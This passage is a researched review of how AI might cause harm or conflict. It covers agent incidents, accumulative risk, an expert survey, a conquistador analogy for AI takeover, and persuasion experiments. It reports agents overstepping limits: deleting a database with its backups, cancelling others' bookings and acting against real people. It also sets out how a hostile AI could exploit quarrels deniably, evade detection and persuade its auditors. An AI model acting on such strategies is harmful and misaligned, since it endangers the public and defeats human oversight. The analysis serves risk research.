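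The incidents of 2026 are better evidence that AIs can do harm as a by-product of a task than that they would turn people against one another that way. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database with all its backups. Another agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. The AI Security Institute's case of the invented supporter, which Christiano described in his lectures, came from a test that the institute ran 122 times. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. These agents harmed or tried to pressure individuals who were in their way, but none is reported to have turned one group against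 another.

In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (Schneier, 2026), Schneier objects to describing such cases as "going rogue" because the phrase takes responsibility away from whoever gave the instructions, often people at the AI companies. This is a fair complaint about blame, but it doesn't settle what the system was aiming at, since a company can be responsible for an AI that has a harmful aim.

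### Small harms that add up

A catastrophe might happen without any single AI system doing much damage. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanent collapse. In the *decisive* kind, a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster, as in Bostrom's scenario. In the *accumulative* kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

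Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Governments watch everyone, and fake videos are so common that people struggle to hold a rational public debate. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots start. People who have spent years absorbing propaganda don't trust each other enough to restore order, and governments with crises at home can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

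In this scenario, distrust is dangerous mainly because it makes recovery less likely. Suppose a society has a 2% chance of a huge blackout each year and recovers from 99% of them. Its chance of collapse over 20 years is about 0.4%. If distrust cuts the chance of recovery to 80%, the chance of collapse rises to 7.7%. Blackouts are no more common than before, so someone who studied only how often they happen would miss the increased risk.

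One objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that past collapses didn't end humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and COVID-19 did show how fast trouble can spread. But most countries recovered from the pandemic, and her hypothesis requires a permanent collapse. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and indicates what to monitor, though she accepts that researchers still have to find the warning signs and test the hypothesis in simulations.

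The story also contains more plotting than the word "accumulative" suggests. Somebody orchestrated the attack on the power grids and others ran the disinformation campaigns, but nobody intended the whole result. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She also recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, because the decisive danger remains.

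### Losing control in peacetime

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different slow process, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI organising a takeover. It argues that these institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human work. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour. If AI did the work, most of that money would stop going to workers. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

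Competition drives the change, because a company that insists on humans making decisions may lose to one that lets AI make them faster. The winners can then spend their profits on swaying politics and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs or influence. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could give states unprecedented power over culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to act together.

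None of this requires social conflict. People could grow richer for years, without riots or war, while their share of the decisions shrinks. The risk of conflict comes mainly from people losing the protection they have because governments need them. Kulveit and colleagues note that even murderous regimes have depended on human beings and have eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime with AI workers and soldiers could continue a war or a persecution long after its people stopped cooperating.

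Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its owner wants would not prevent this. Signs of danger would include a falling share of income going to workers and people making fewer of the important decisions. Agent-5's rise in *AI 2027* would produce many of the same signs, because politicians and generals in that story also hand over their work to an AI that does it better.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

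The best survey on these risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), rates several of them separately. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

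The experts considered 24 risks. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming nobody would take new precautions and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. Each risk had between 34 and 163 experts with the relevant knowledge.

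The study doesn't sort its risks by whether anyone planned the harm, so the second column below is only a rough match.

| Risk | Closest explanation | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People misusing AI | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Ordinary people losing influence | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | An AI with a plan | About 17% | 9% |
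| Races between companies or states | Harm that nobody intends | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information that AI spreads by accident | Harm that nobody intends | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The experts rated misuse slightly above an AI with its own goals. The 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) easily includes the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals. Dangerous capabilities scored highest at 21.5%, a category that deliberately combines misuse, misalignment and accidents.

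All the experts could also name the three risks that concerned them most. Disinformation and influence, which the study defines as something people do deliberately with AI, was on 22.1% of the lists. "Loss of consensus reality", which covers filter bubbles and personalised falsehoods, was on 21.6%. The difference is about one expert, so on political division the panel named deliberate misuse about as often as something closer to a by-product.

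These figures don't measure how likely AI is to cause conflict. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic even if it united people. Nobody asked the panel whether an AI with its own goals would divide people or attack them directly. Saeri and colleagues also warn that AI risk specialists who volunteer for a survey on the subject may be more worried than other experts. Some panel members thought AI was too primitive to have goals of its own, while others considered its capacity for deception well demonstrated.

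### An unplanned process can help an AI with a plan

Even if most conflict from AI is accidental, a hostile AI could take advantage of it. If feeds are already making people hate each other, the AI can benefit without doing anything, which leaves no plot to discover. It could also add to the conflict deliberately. If the feeds already produced nine tenths of the intended effect, the campaign of 200 small acts that carried an 87% risk of exposure would need only 20, and the risk would fall to 18%. The AI's part would also be easier to deny, because the feeds were already causing conflict.

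Training can also produce aims that nobody chose. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways, which they call *emergent misalignment*. An aim to divide people could also grow out of an ordinary business goal. Suppose lawmakers want to ban feeds that maximise engagement. By Omohundro's reasoning, a capable AI whose goal is to maximise engagement would have a reason to stop them, and one way would be to set them against each other. A simple ranking program couldn't do this because it has no representation of lawmakers, but an AI agent that managed the whole site might.

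These replies show that accident and intention can work together, but not that intention is common. Someone who thinks by-products are the larger danger can accept both replies and still put most of the money into work on feeds, propaganda and power grids.

### Telling a plan from a by-product

Rising hostility can look the same whatever caused it. Kierans and colleagues propose a measure of conflict that illustrates this. For a single issue with mutually exclusive goals, the measure is the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group want incompatible things. In a town of 100 people who split 90 to 10 over such an issue, the chance is 18%. If the town moves to an even split, it rises to 51%. The figure would be the same whether people changed their minds because of a foreign government, a profitable feed or a hostile AI, or by thinking about the issue themselves.

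The feed's records may not settle the matter either. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* points out that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned more about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

To tell whether conflict is a by-product or a plan, investigators would do better to look for evidence on which the two explanations disagree, such as what happens when a company stops optimizing its feed for engagement. Experiments that alter people's social media feeds can provide some of that evidence.

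| Explanation | If the feed stops rewarding engagement | Where hostility should grow most | Likely traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misusing AI | It continues while the campaign has money | Among groups the campaigners want to weaken | Payments, accounts and instructions |
| A feed that profits from anger | It fades, at least in part | Wherever anger gets the most clicks | Training goals and ranking rules |
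| Many harms adding up | It changes little, because the feed is one cause among many | Where several institutions are failing at once | Slow decline in many sectors |
| A hostile AI | It moves to another channel | Among people who could restrain the AI | Actions that no user's task explains |

The strongest evidence of a plan would be an AI that keeps provoking quarrels even when they get it fewer clicks, especially quarrels among the officials who oversee it. An AI behaving differently during tests would be weaker evidence. As the Volkswagen example suggests, a system could learn to cheat on a test simply because cheating earned a better score.

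One sign would rarely be enough to show that a hostile AI was behind a country's quarrels. Suppose investigators put the chance at 1%, then find a sign that would appear 90% of the time if such an AI were responsible and 5% of the time if it were not. The chance rises to only about 15%. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise it to about 77%. A careful AI could make such signs scarce by provoking only quarrels that also bring in clicks, but it would then have to leave alone many of the people it most wanted to divide.

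## What the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show about winning by division

No AI is known to have conquered anyone by turning people against each other, but people have tried it, and writers on AI takeover often cite the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. Shulman used them to argue that human factions might do much of an AI's fighting, and Clymer draws on them too. Daniel Kokotajlo makes the argument most fully in his 2020 post *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, which adds a third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

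### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. The Aztecs ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces to the east, had resisted the Aztecs for decades.

The Tlaxcalans nearly destroyed Cortés before they joined him. The historian Ross Hassig writes in *Xicotencatl* that fighting that September left Cortés with about 250 Spaniards, some of them unfit, ten wounded horses and fewer than a hundred local warriors, and that he would eventually have been defeated. A quarrel inside Tlaxcala saved him. Xicotencatl, the commanding general, wanted to keep fighting, but Maxixcatl, who ruled a rival province, wanted peace, perhaps partly because a victory would have made Xicotencatl more powerful.

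The Spaniards also offered the Tlaxcalans a military advantage. Armies in central Mexico tried to break the enemy's formation and send troops through the gap, which was very hard when both sides had the same weapons. Spanish horsemen, crossbows and guns could break a formation, and the Tlaxcalans had enough men to exploit the gap. Their council ordered Xicotencatl to stop fighting the Spaniards. He refused, but part of his army went home, and Cortés got his alliance.

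Cortés's alliance with Tlaxcala survived his expulsion from Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, by which time he had lost more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans. Tlaxcala's rulers took him in but increased their demands, asking for lordship over three other cities. In 1521 they sent a reported 60,000 men to help besiege the Aztec capital. In *Native conquistadors*, the archaeologist David Carballo (2021) likewise writes that they contributed tens of thousands of warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of local warfare. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards at the siege and, by Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 allies. After the victory, the Spaniards broke their treaties and took control of the region.

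### Pizarro and Albuquerque

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The brothers Huascar and Atahualpa had just fought a war over the throne. Sheppard's *The Inca Civil War* traces the war to the death of their father, Huayna Capac. Huascar had succeeded him in Cuzco, the capital, but Atahualpa, who was based in the north, had defeated Huascar. Pizarro told Atahualpa that he came in peace, then ambushed and captured him when they met. He gave orders through Atahualpa for months and then killed him.

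Atahualpa's enemies sided with Pizarro. *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003) describes how two northern peoples, the Cañaris and the Chachapoyas, joined him out of an old hatred of the Incas, who had conquered them. Atahualpa had also punished both peoples during his war. Manco Inca, a prince in Cuzco, helped Pizarro at first because he wanted Atahualpa's northern troops gone.

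Manco turned on the Spaniards in 1536, besieged them in Cuzco and called on all the empire's former subjects to join him. The Chachapoyas refused, and one of their chiefs, Guamán, captured Manco's envoy and killed the whole party. According to HistoryNet, there were 196 Spaniards in Cuzco when the siege began, with some 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies. The historian Matthew Restall writes that the allies later numbered more than 4,000, after two of Manco's brothers changed sides.

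Albuquerque had a narrower aim. In 1506 he helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and Kokotajlo says he had largely succeeded by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His ships were better than his enemies', though in several battles the enemy had more cannon. He also relied on local allies such as Timoji, a Hindu sea captain who encouraged him in 1510 to take Goa from its Muslim ruler. Kokotajlo gives no numbers for these allies. He is not a historian and first heard of Albuquerque on the day he began the post.

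### Why small advantages might be enough

Kokotajlo was answering the argument that an AI starting in one laboratory would need almost god-like abilities to take over, because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Without allies, Cortés was never stronger than the Aztecs. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo described military takeover as a diplomatic process in which a conqueror persuades some people to obey him, wins a battle with their help and uses the victory to recruit more. In the discussion on the forum LessWrong, he said native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army.

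Kokotajlo thinks two modest advantages were enough to start this process. One was technology, such as horses and steel armour, although the Aztecs killed men who had both. The other was skill in diplomacy and strategy, which he attributes to practice. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century sailing around Africa, taking ports and building forts. To show that technology didn't explain everything, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico.

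He may be right about their lack of skill, but the 500 warriors might also have failed because they would have come from a town with old enemies, who might have refused to follow them. Cortés had no history with anyone in Mexico, so people who would never have served each other could each make a deal with him. An AI might share this advantage, since a government that would never take help from its neighbour might take it from a machine.

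Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over without inventing any new weapon. He suggests picturing a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers somehow end up in charge. He says the cases are suggestive but don't prove anything about AI.

### Disease and disorder

Matthew Barnett and others objected that European diseases were responsible for much of the conquerors' success. According to SuperSummary's guide to *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall gives five explanations for the outcome, starting with epidemic disease and then disunity among the native peoples.

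Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that even a terrible epidemic would have left the Spaniards hugely outnumbered. If an empire has 10,000 people for every invader and loses 90% of its people, it still has 1,000 for every invader. Barnett thought this missed the main damage, because a society that has lost 90% of its people can hardly function as one. He also doubted that AI would emerge in a world already in complete disarray, and thought that if it did, whatever had caused the disarray would deserve more attention than the AI.

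Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this, adding the caveat that his conclusion held "In times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. Before reading one of them, by the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott, he published his expectations, and he then checked them in *predictions questions about conquistadors*. He concluded that Cortés would have had at least a 10% chance of success without the epidemic, partly because Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months through the captive emperor, Moctezuma, before it arrived.

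Historians disagree about whether Cortés seized Moctezuma and ruled through him during those months. Hassig accepts that he did. According to a review on the history site Not Even Past, Restall's later book on the two men argues that Moctezuma was neither a puppet nor a prisoner. If Restall is right, Kokotajlo's best evidence that Cortés could have won without disease largely disappears.

The smallpox epidemic also hurt both sides. It arrived in 1520 with a Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, and it killed both Moctezuma's successor and Maxixcatl, Cortés's main supporter in Tlaxcala. In Prescott's account of Peru, disease helped cause the civil war that Pizarro exploited, so disease and division are hardly rival explanations there.

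### Allies with plans of their own

Recent historians raise a more basic objection, to the old question of how a few Spaniards beat huge empires. Dyck (2024), reviewing eight books in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, criticises that question as misleading. The historians under review ask instead why so many different people joined the same alliances. Restall now regrets even the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often formed the alliances themselves. Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

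The city of Cholula had recently left Tlaxcala's side for the Aztecs' when Cortés went there in October 1519 and massacred its nobles. Cholula wasn't on the direct road to Tenochtitlan, and Hassig thinks the Tlaxcalans probably prompted the trip. They got back an important ally and learned whether the Spaniards would fight for them. If Hassig is right, the Tlaxcalans used Cortés to settle a quarrel at least as much as he used them.

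Cortés also couldn't command his allies. When the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in a battle in June 1521, many of his allies left, and he didn't punish them. If he had so little control, the conquest is weak evidence that a small force can direct a war among other people, and better evidence that it can emerge as the winner of a war that other people wanted.

The Tlaxcalans misjudged what would follow the Aztecs' defeat. Carballo explains that a dominant city in their world taxed its subjects but usually left them to run their own affairs, while Spain was building an empire that ruled directly. The Tlaxcalans could estimate their chance of beating the Aztecs quite well, but they had no experience of a victor like Spain.

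One critic told Kokotajlo that the Spaniards hadn't really conquered most of these people until much later. He replied that what matters is when people lose their last realistic chance to expel an invader, even if the worst consequences come a century later. Tlaxcala fits this fairly well. It kept some self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century, but under the Spanish crown.

### Why nobody divided the conquerors

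The conquerors also fought each other. Cortés defied a Spanish governor, who sent a force twice the size of Cortés's own to arrest him. Pizarro's side fought a civil war, and Albuquerque took Malacca against a rival commander's orders. Kokotajlo found it astonishing that no local ruler exploited these divisions to defeat all the conquerors.

Some rulers tried to use the newcomers. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall believes Moctezuma thought he could manipulate the Spaniards and use them to strengthen his own rule. In Peru, Andean peoples fought in the Spaniards' civil wars, though Spaniards would still rule whichever side won. Bravo Guerreira describes Chachapoya troops joining the royal army against Diego de Almagro the younger.

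The Spaniards were quarrelling over who would lead the conquest and keep the profits. When Cortés defeated the men who had come to arrest him, the survivors joined his army, since he could offer them a share of Mexico. A quarrel helps an outsider only if one side would rather join the outsider than give in to its rival. Many of the Aztecs' and Incas' subjects preferred to join the Spaniards, but few Spaniards would rather have joined the Aztecs or Incas than give in to a Spanish rival.

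Likewise, people could use a quarrel between two hostile AIs only if one of them expected a better deal from people than from the other AI.

### Exploiting a quarrel and creating one

An outsider can exploit an existing quarrel by joining it, make it worse, or create a new one between people who would otherwise have stayed at peace. Nearly all the quarrels that helped the Spanish in Mexico and Peru began before the conquests.

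| Quarrel | Before the Spaniards took part | What the Spaniards did |
|---|---|---|
| Tlaxcala against the Aztecs | Decades of hostility | Joined Tlaxcala |
| Maxixcatl against Xicotencatl | Two provinces competing to lead Tlaxcala | Hanged Xicotencatl in 1521 |
| Totonacs against the Aztecs | The Totonacs paid tribute | Promised the Totonacs help |
| Atahualpa against Huascar's side | A civil war that Atahualpa had just won | Killed Atahualpa and worked with Manco |
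| Cañaris and Chachapoyas against the Incas | Conquest, then reprisals | Accepted their help |

The promise to the Totonacs comes closest to making a quarrel worse, because subjects who dislike paying tribute are more likely to rebel if someone offers to protect them. HistoryNet's review of Restall's later book says Cortés survived a civil war "partly of his own making". But the Europeans did not set two friendly peoples against each other in any of these cases.

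A hostile AI would need less persuasion to exploit a quarrel than to create one. Cortés had to find people who already hated the Aztecs, such as the Tlaxcalans, and offer them a plausible way to win. The conquests are therefore evidence that a plan like U3's in Clymer's story, which builds on an existing dispute over Taiwan, could work. They provide almost no evidence that an AI could start a war between countries that trust each other.

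### The conquests that failed

Choosing famous conquerors makes conquest look easier than it was. Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked, and he did predict that a third case would exist before he found Albuquerque. But he was looking for another success, so his search would never have turned up a failure.

Several Spanish expeditions failed. Macmillan's *Unsuccessful Attempts to Secure New World Riches* lists Juan Ponce de León, whom Calusa warriors killed in Florida, and Hernando de Soto, who looked for another Peru in North America and died without finding one. *The Western Invasion* adds a colony in Florida that a hurricane ruined and three more attempts there between 1560 and 1563, after which Philip II of Spain gave up. Pedro de Alvarado had served under Cortés, but Dyck writes that his 1534 expedition to the northern Inca lands met disaster in the snow of the Andes. Another Spaniard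 had already founded Quito.

In his talk, Kokotajlo said that most such failures happened because the explorers found little and starved, since the Americas had no other empires as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas. This is a fair defence of his success rate, but it also limits his conclusion, because both Spanish victories depended on an empire with a capital to capture and many resentful subjects. Small forces did much worse where these were missing.

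Yucatán is a clearer test of division as a strategy. Restall writes that Spaniards under the Montejo family tried desperately to understand local politics so they could find or create a rivalry like the one between Tlaxcala and the Aztecs. They ended up with a series of often unreliable alliances with Maya dynasties that each held a small area, and they never controlled the whole peninsula. A critic in Kokotajlo's follow-up discussion argued that the Maya were more resilient because they were already fragmented. Park and Tegmark's model predicts that splitting people up weakens them against a strong enemy, but an enemy that needs a large ally may find that no single group is big enough.

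The Aztecs also failed to divide their enemies. Several early accounts say they tried to win over the Tlaxcalan Xicotencatl, and in one version he plotted with them to kill Cortés after the flight of 1520. Hassig doubts the plot, because the two conquistadors who mention Xicotencatl's dealings with the Aztecs wrote about forty and sixty years later. Still, Xicotencatl seems to have argued against renewing the Spanish alliance. He had a strong case, since Cortés had just lost most of his army, but the other rulers rejected it. The Aztecs couldn't exploit this division because most Tlaxcalan leaders still saw them as the greater enemy.

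A conqueror could easily waste an offer of help, as Soto did during the march on Cuzco. A chief sent two envoys to offer the Spaniards 300 warriors. Bravo Guerreira recounts that Soto suspected the envoys without good reason, tortured them and sent them back mutilated.

### How closely an AI resembles the conquistadors

The strongest part of the comparison is the exchange between a small partner with rare abilities and a large one with an army. The Spaniards could break an enemy formation but needed the Tlaxcalans, who could not break it themselves, to fill the gap. An AI that was very good at hacking or planning could be just as valuable to a government that already had soldiers. That government might also repeat the Tlaxcalans' mistake of assuming that a partner who could help it win would behave like an ordinary ally afterwards.

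The comparison is weaker on reinforcements. Cortés landed with about 500 men, lost more than 865 and still had about 1,000 for the siege, so more than 1,300 must have arrived after him. An AI could replace its losses by copying itself, but only onto computers it could reach. More importantly, the Aztecs couldn't attack Spain, so another expedition could have sailed even if they had killed Cortés. But people who caught a hostile AI early might be able to shut down every copy, because the copies would be running on computers in their own buildings.

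The Spaniards were also physically there. Pizarro's men captured Atahualpa themselves, and Cortés's horsemen broke enemy lines. An AI without robots would have to persuade people to do such things for it. Taking one leader hostage might also achieve much less today, because most governments have a deputy ready to take over.

The conquistadors operated in plain sight, which made betrayal easier to imagine but also helped them recruit. Kokotajlo argues that people rally to a conqueror who looks like the most obvious alternative to the current ruler, but a hidden AI can't offer itself as an alternative. The conquests are therefore better evidence for an AI that openly allies itself with a country than for one that secretly provokes a war. An openly allied AI would give up most of its deniability.

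People today also know more about the danger than the Incas did. Kokotajlo found that the Incas had not heard about the Aztecs' defeat, while Pizarro had talked to Cortés about it. Modern governments can read dozens of accounts of how an AI might betray them, though an AI can read them too.

Knowing about earlier conquests didn't always stop people from siding with the Spaniards. Restall notes that the Kaqchikel and the K'iche', the two largest Maya groups in highland Guatemala, had both sent ambassadors to Mexico City a year or two before Alvarado invaded in 1524, so both could have learned what the Spaniards had done there. The Kaqchikel still joined Alvarado against the K'iche', and later rebelled against the Spaniards twice without driving them out.

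## Whether AI can turn people against one another

The Tlaxcalans hated the Aztecs long before Cortés arrived. An AI that wanted to divide a more peaceful society, or to make an old quarrel much worse, would have to do it mostly with words. Researchers have tested how AI influences people in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. But "turning people against one another" can mean several things, and evidence that AI can do one of them isn't evidence that it can do the others.

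Suppose a woman talks to a chatbot and comes to think her country should admit fewer immigrants. Her opinion has changed, but she may still like her neighbour, who disagrees. If she starts to despise him for disagreeing, her affective polarisation has risen. If she smashes his window, she has acted on that hostility.

A hostile AI that wanted to disrupt a coordinated response would mainly need to make people hostile to one another, because people who despise each other are unlikely to join a risky plan together. To cause civil violence, it would also have to move people to act. Changing opinions on ordinary policies would do neither by itself, but changing opinions about the AI, such as whether to shut it down, could matter a great deal.

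### Changing opinions

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults argued about politics with one of 19 language models in a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025). Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

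Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's views 8.3 points more than the control group's. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, and 26.5 points if they initially disagreed with the statement.

The volume of information explained much of the effect. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The most persuasive models still tended to make more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall.

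A hostile AI wouldn't need to be very large to argue this well. Using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A small open model with some extra training in persuasion did as well as the weaker GPT-4o version.

Those experiments left open whether a skilled person could do better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI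 and see what it would have said in their place, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

People matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a person, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Whether listeners felt that a speaker had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the speaker's claims were false.

AI is therefore already better than expert humans at changing opinions in a written conversation between strangers. This is still far below the social manipulation superpower that Bostrom describes. A more realistic danger, which Hackenburg and colleagues mention briefly, is that a misaligned AI might win over the people who audit it. It would need to persuade only a few people, and they would already be reading what it wrote.

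### Raising hostility

Agreement with a policy reveals little about how someone feels towards the other side. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on hostility. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds on X. A language model flagged political posts that combined several kinds of hostile or anti-democratic content, such as contempt for the other party, support for political violence or opposition to working together.

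The extension pushed nearly all of these posts far down the feed for some participants. For others, it added more of them, choosing posts that matched the participant's politics. After a week, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of the usual growth in dislike between American parties.

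The experiment used people's real feeds on X, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few were likely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the colder group runs from 0.17 to 4.79 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

The two effects were also surprisingly similar in size, even though one treatment removed 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen and the other added only 23%. If hostility rose in proportion to the number of posts, removing them should have had about four times the effect of adding them. Posts from people's own side may have an unusually strong effect, or chance may account for much of the discrepancy. Either way, we can't assume that an AI that doubled the number of hostile posts would double the hostility.

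Earlier experiments on feeds had mixed results. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarisation from showing posts chronologically or from showing fewer posts by like-minded sources. Piccardi and colleagues think such changes focus on the wrong thing, because a feed with fewer like-minded sources can contain just as much contempt.

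Their data also complicate Russell's argument that feeds have an incentive to make people more extreme. Political posts got more likes and shares than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Removing the hostile posts did not measurably change how much people used X. A company might therefore be able to reduce hostility without losing much usage, though a larger study could find a small drop.

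People wrote the posts in this experiment, and a program decided who saw them. An AI that controlled a major platform's feed could therefore raise hostility without writing any posts, and investigators who looked for fake posts would find none. An AI that had only a collection of accounts would be much less able to do this, because it would depend on someone else's program to show its posts to anyone.

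### Moving people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested on 14,779 British adults whether chatbots could persuade people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and the conversations took about seven minutes. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

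The versions of the chatbot that changed the most minds were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, practically zero. In the second study, telling the chatbot to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The chatbot did best when it could mix all the techniques, including asking people to plan exactly when they would act and leading them from small commitments to larger ones.

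Opinions also moved mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. An AI that wanted unrest might therefore only need to find people who already hated someone but hadn't acted on it, rather than teach moderate people to hate. That would probably be easier, and closer to what Cortés did.

But signing a petition takes almost no effort. The same team also let participants raise money for the petition's sponsor through a more tedious task, clicking a screen up to 100 times. The chatbot added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition about child poverty.

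In the contest against human experts, AI was much better at getting people to give money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a professional from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The professionals raised donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI by 21. But most people approve of giving up part of a small bonus to help children, so the result may not carry over to acts they disapprove of, such as attacking a neighbour. No ethical experiment could test whether a chatbot can persuade people to do that, so the evidence has to come from history, including broadcasts that incited killing.

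### What real campaigns have achieved

The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran thousands of fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 American election. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) combined repeated surveys of about 1,500 Americans with records of the posts in their feeds. 1% of these users accounted for 70% of the exposures to the agency's posts. Strong Republicans saw the most of these posts, but all groups saw far more from American politicians and news organisations. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

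This is the best evidence on what a real attempt at division did to the people it reached, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to see the posts, they studied only one platform, and a sample of that size could easily miss a small effect. The agency may also have wanted to make Americans doubt their elections, and news of the operation may have done that better than the posts did.

AI has since taken over some of the work. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its model Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for paying clients. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones. None of their posts went viral, but the operators seemed to care more about keeping a steady presence than about going viral.

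OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate front. Accounts originating in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. Its website published copied academic work and an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. OpenAI thought the campaign reached relatively small audiences, as did much of the propaganda that Anthropic described in its September 2026 report.

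These reports cover only the campaigns that companies caught, so they may leave out the most skilful ones. But like Eady's results, they suggest that producing material is far easier than getting people to look at it. Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, may have found a way around this problem. It has few human readers and copies its articles across hundreds of web addresses, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training text. If that works, chatbots will repeat its claims to people who chose to consult them.

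### AI that brings people closer

Persuasive chatbots can also weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. In an experiment published in Science in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants then had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the reasons they had given. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. In a 2025 replication with 955 people, the conversations worked about equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert.

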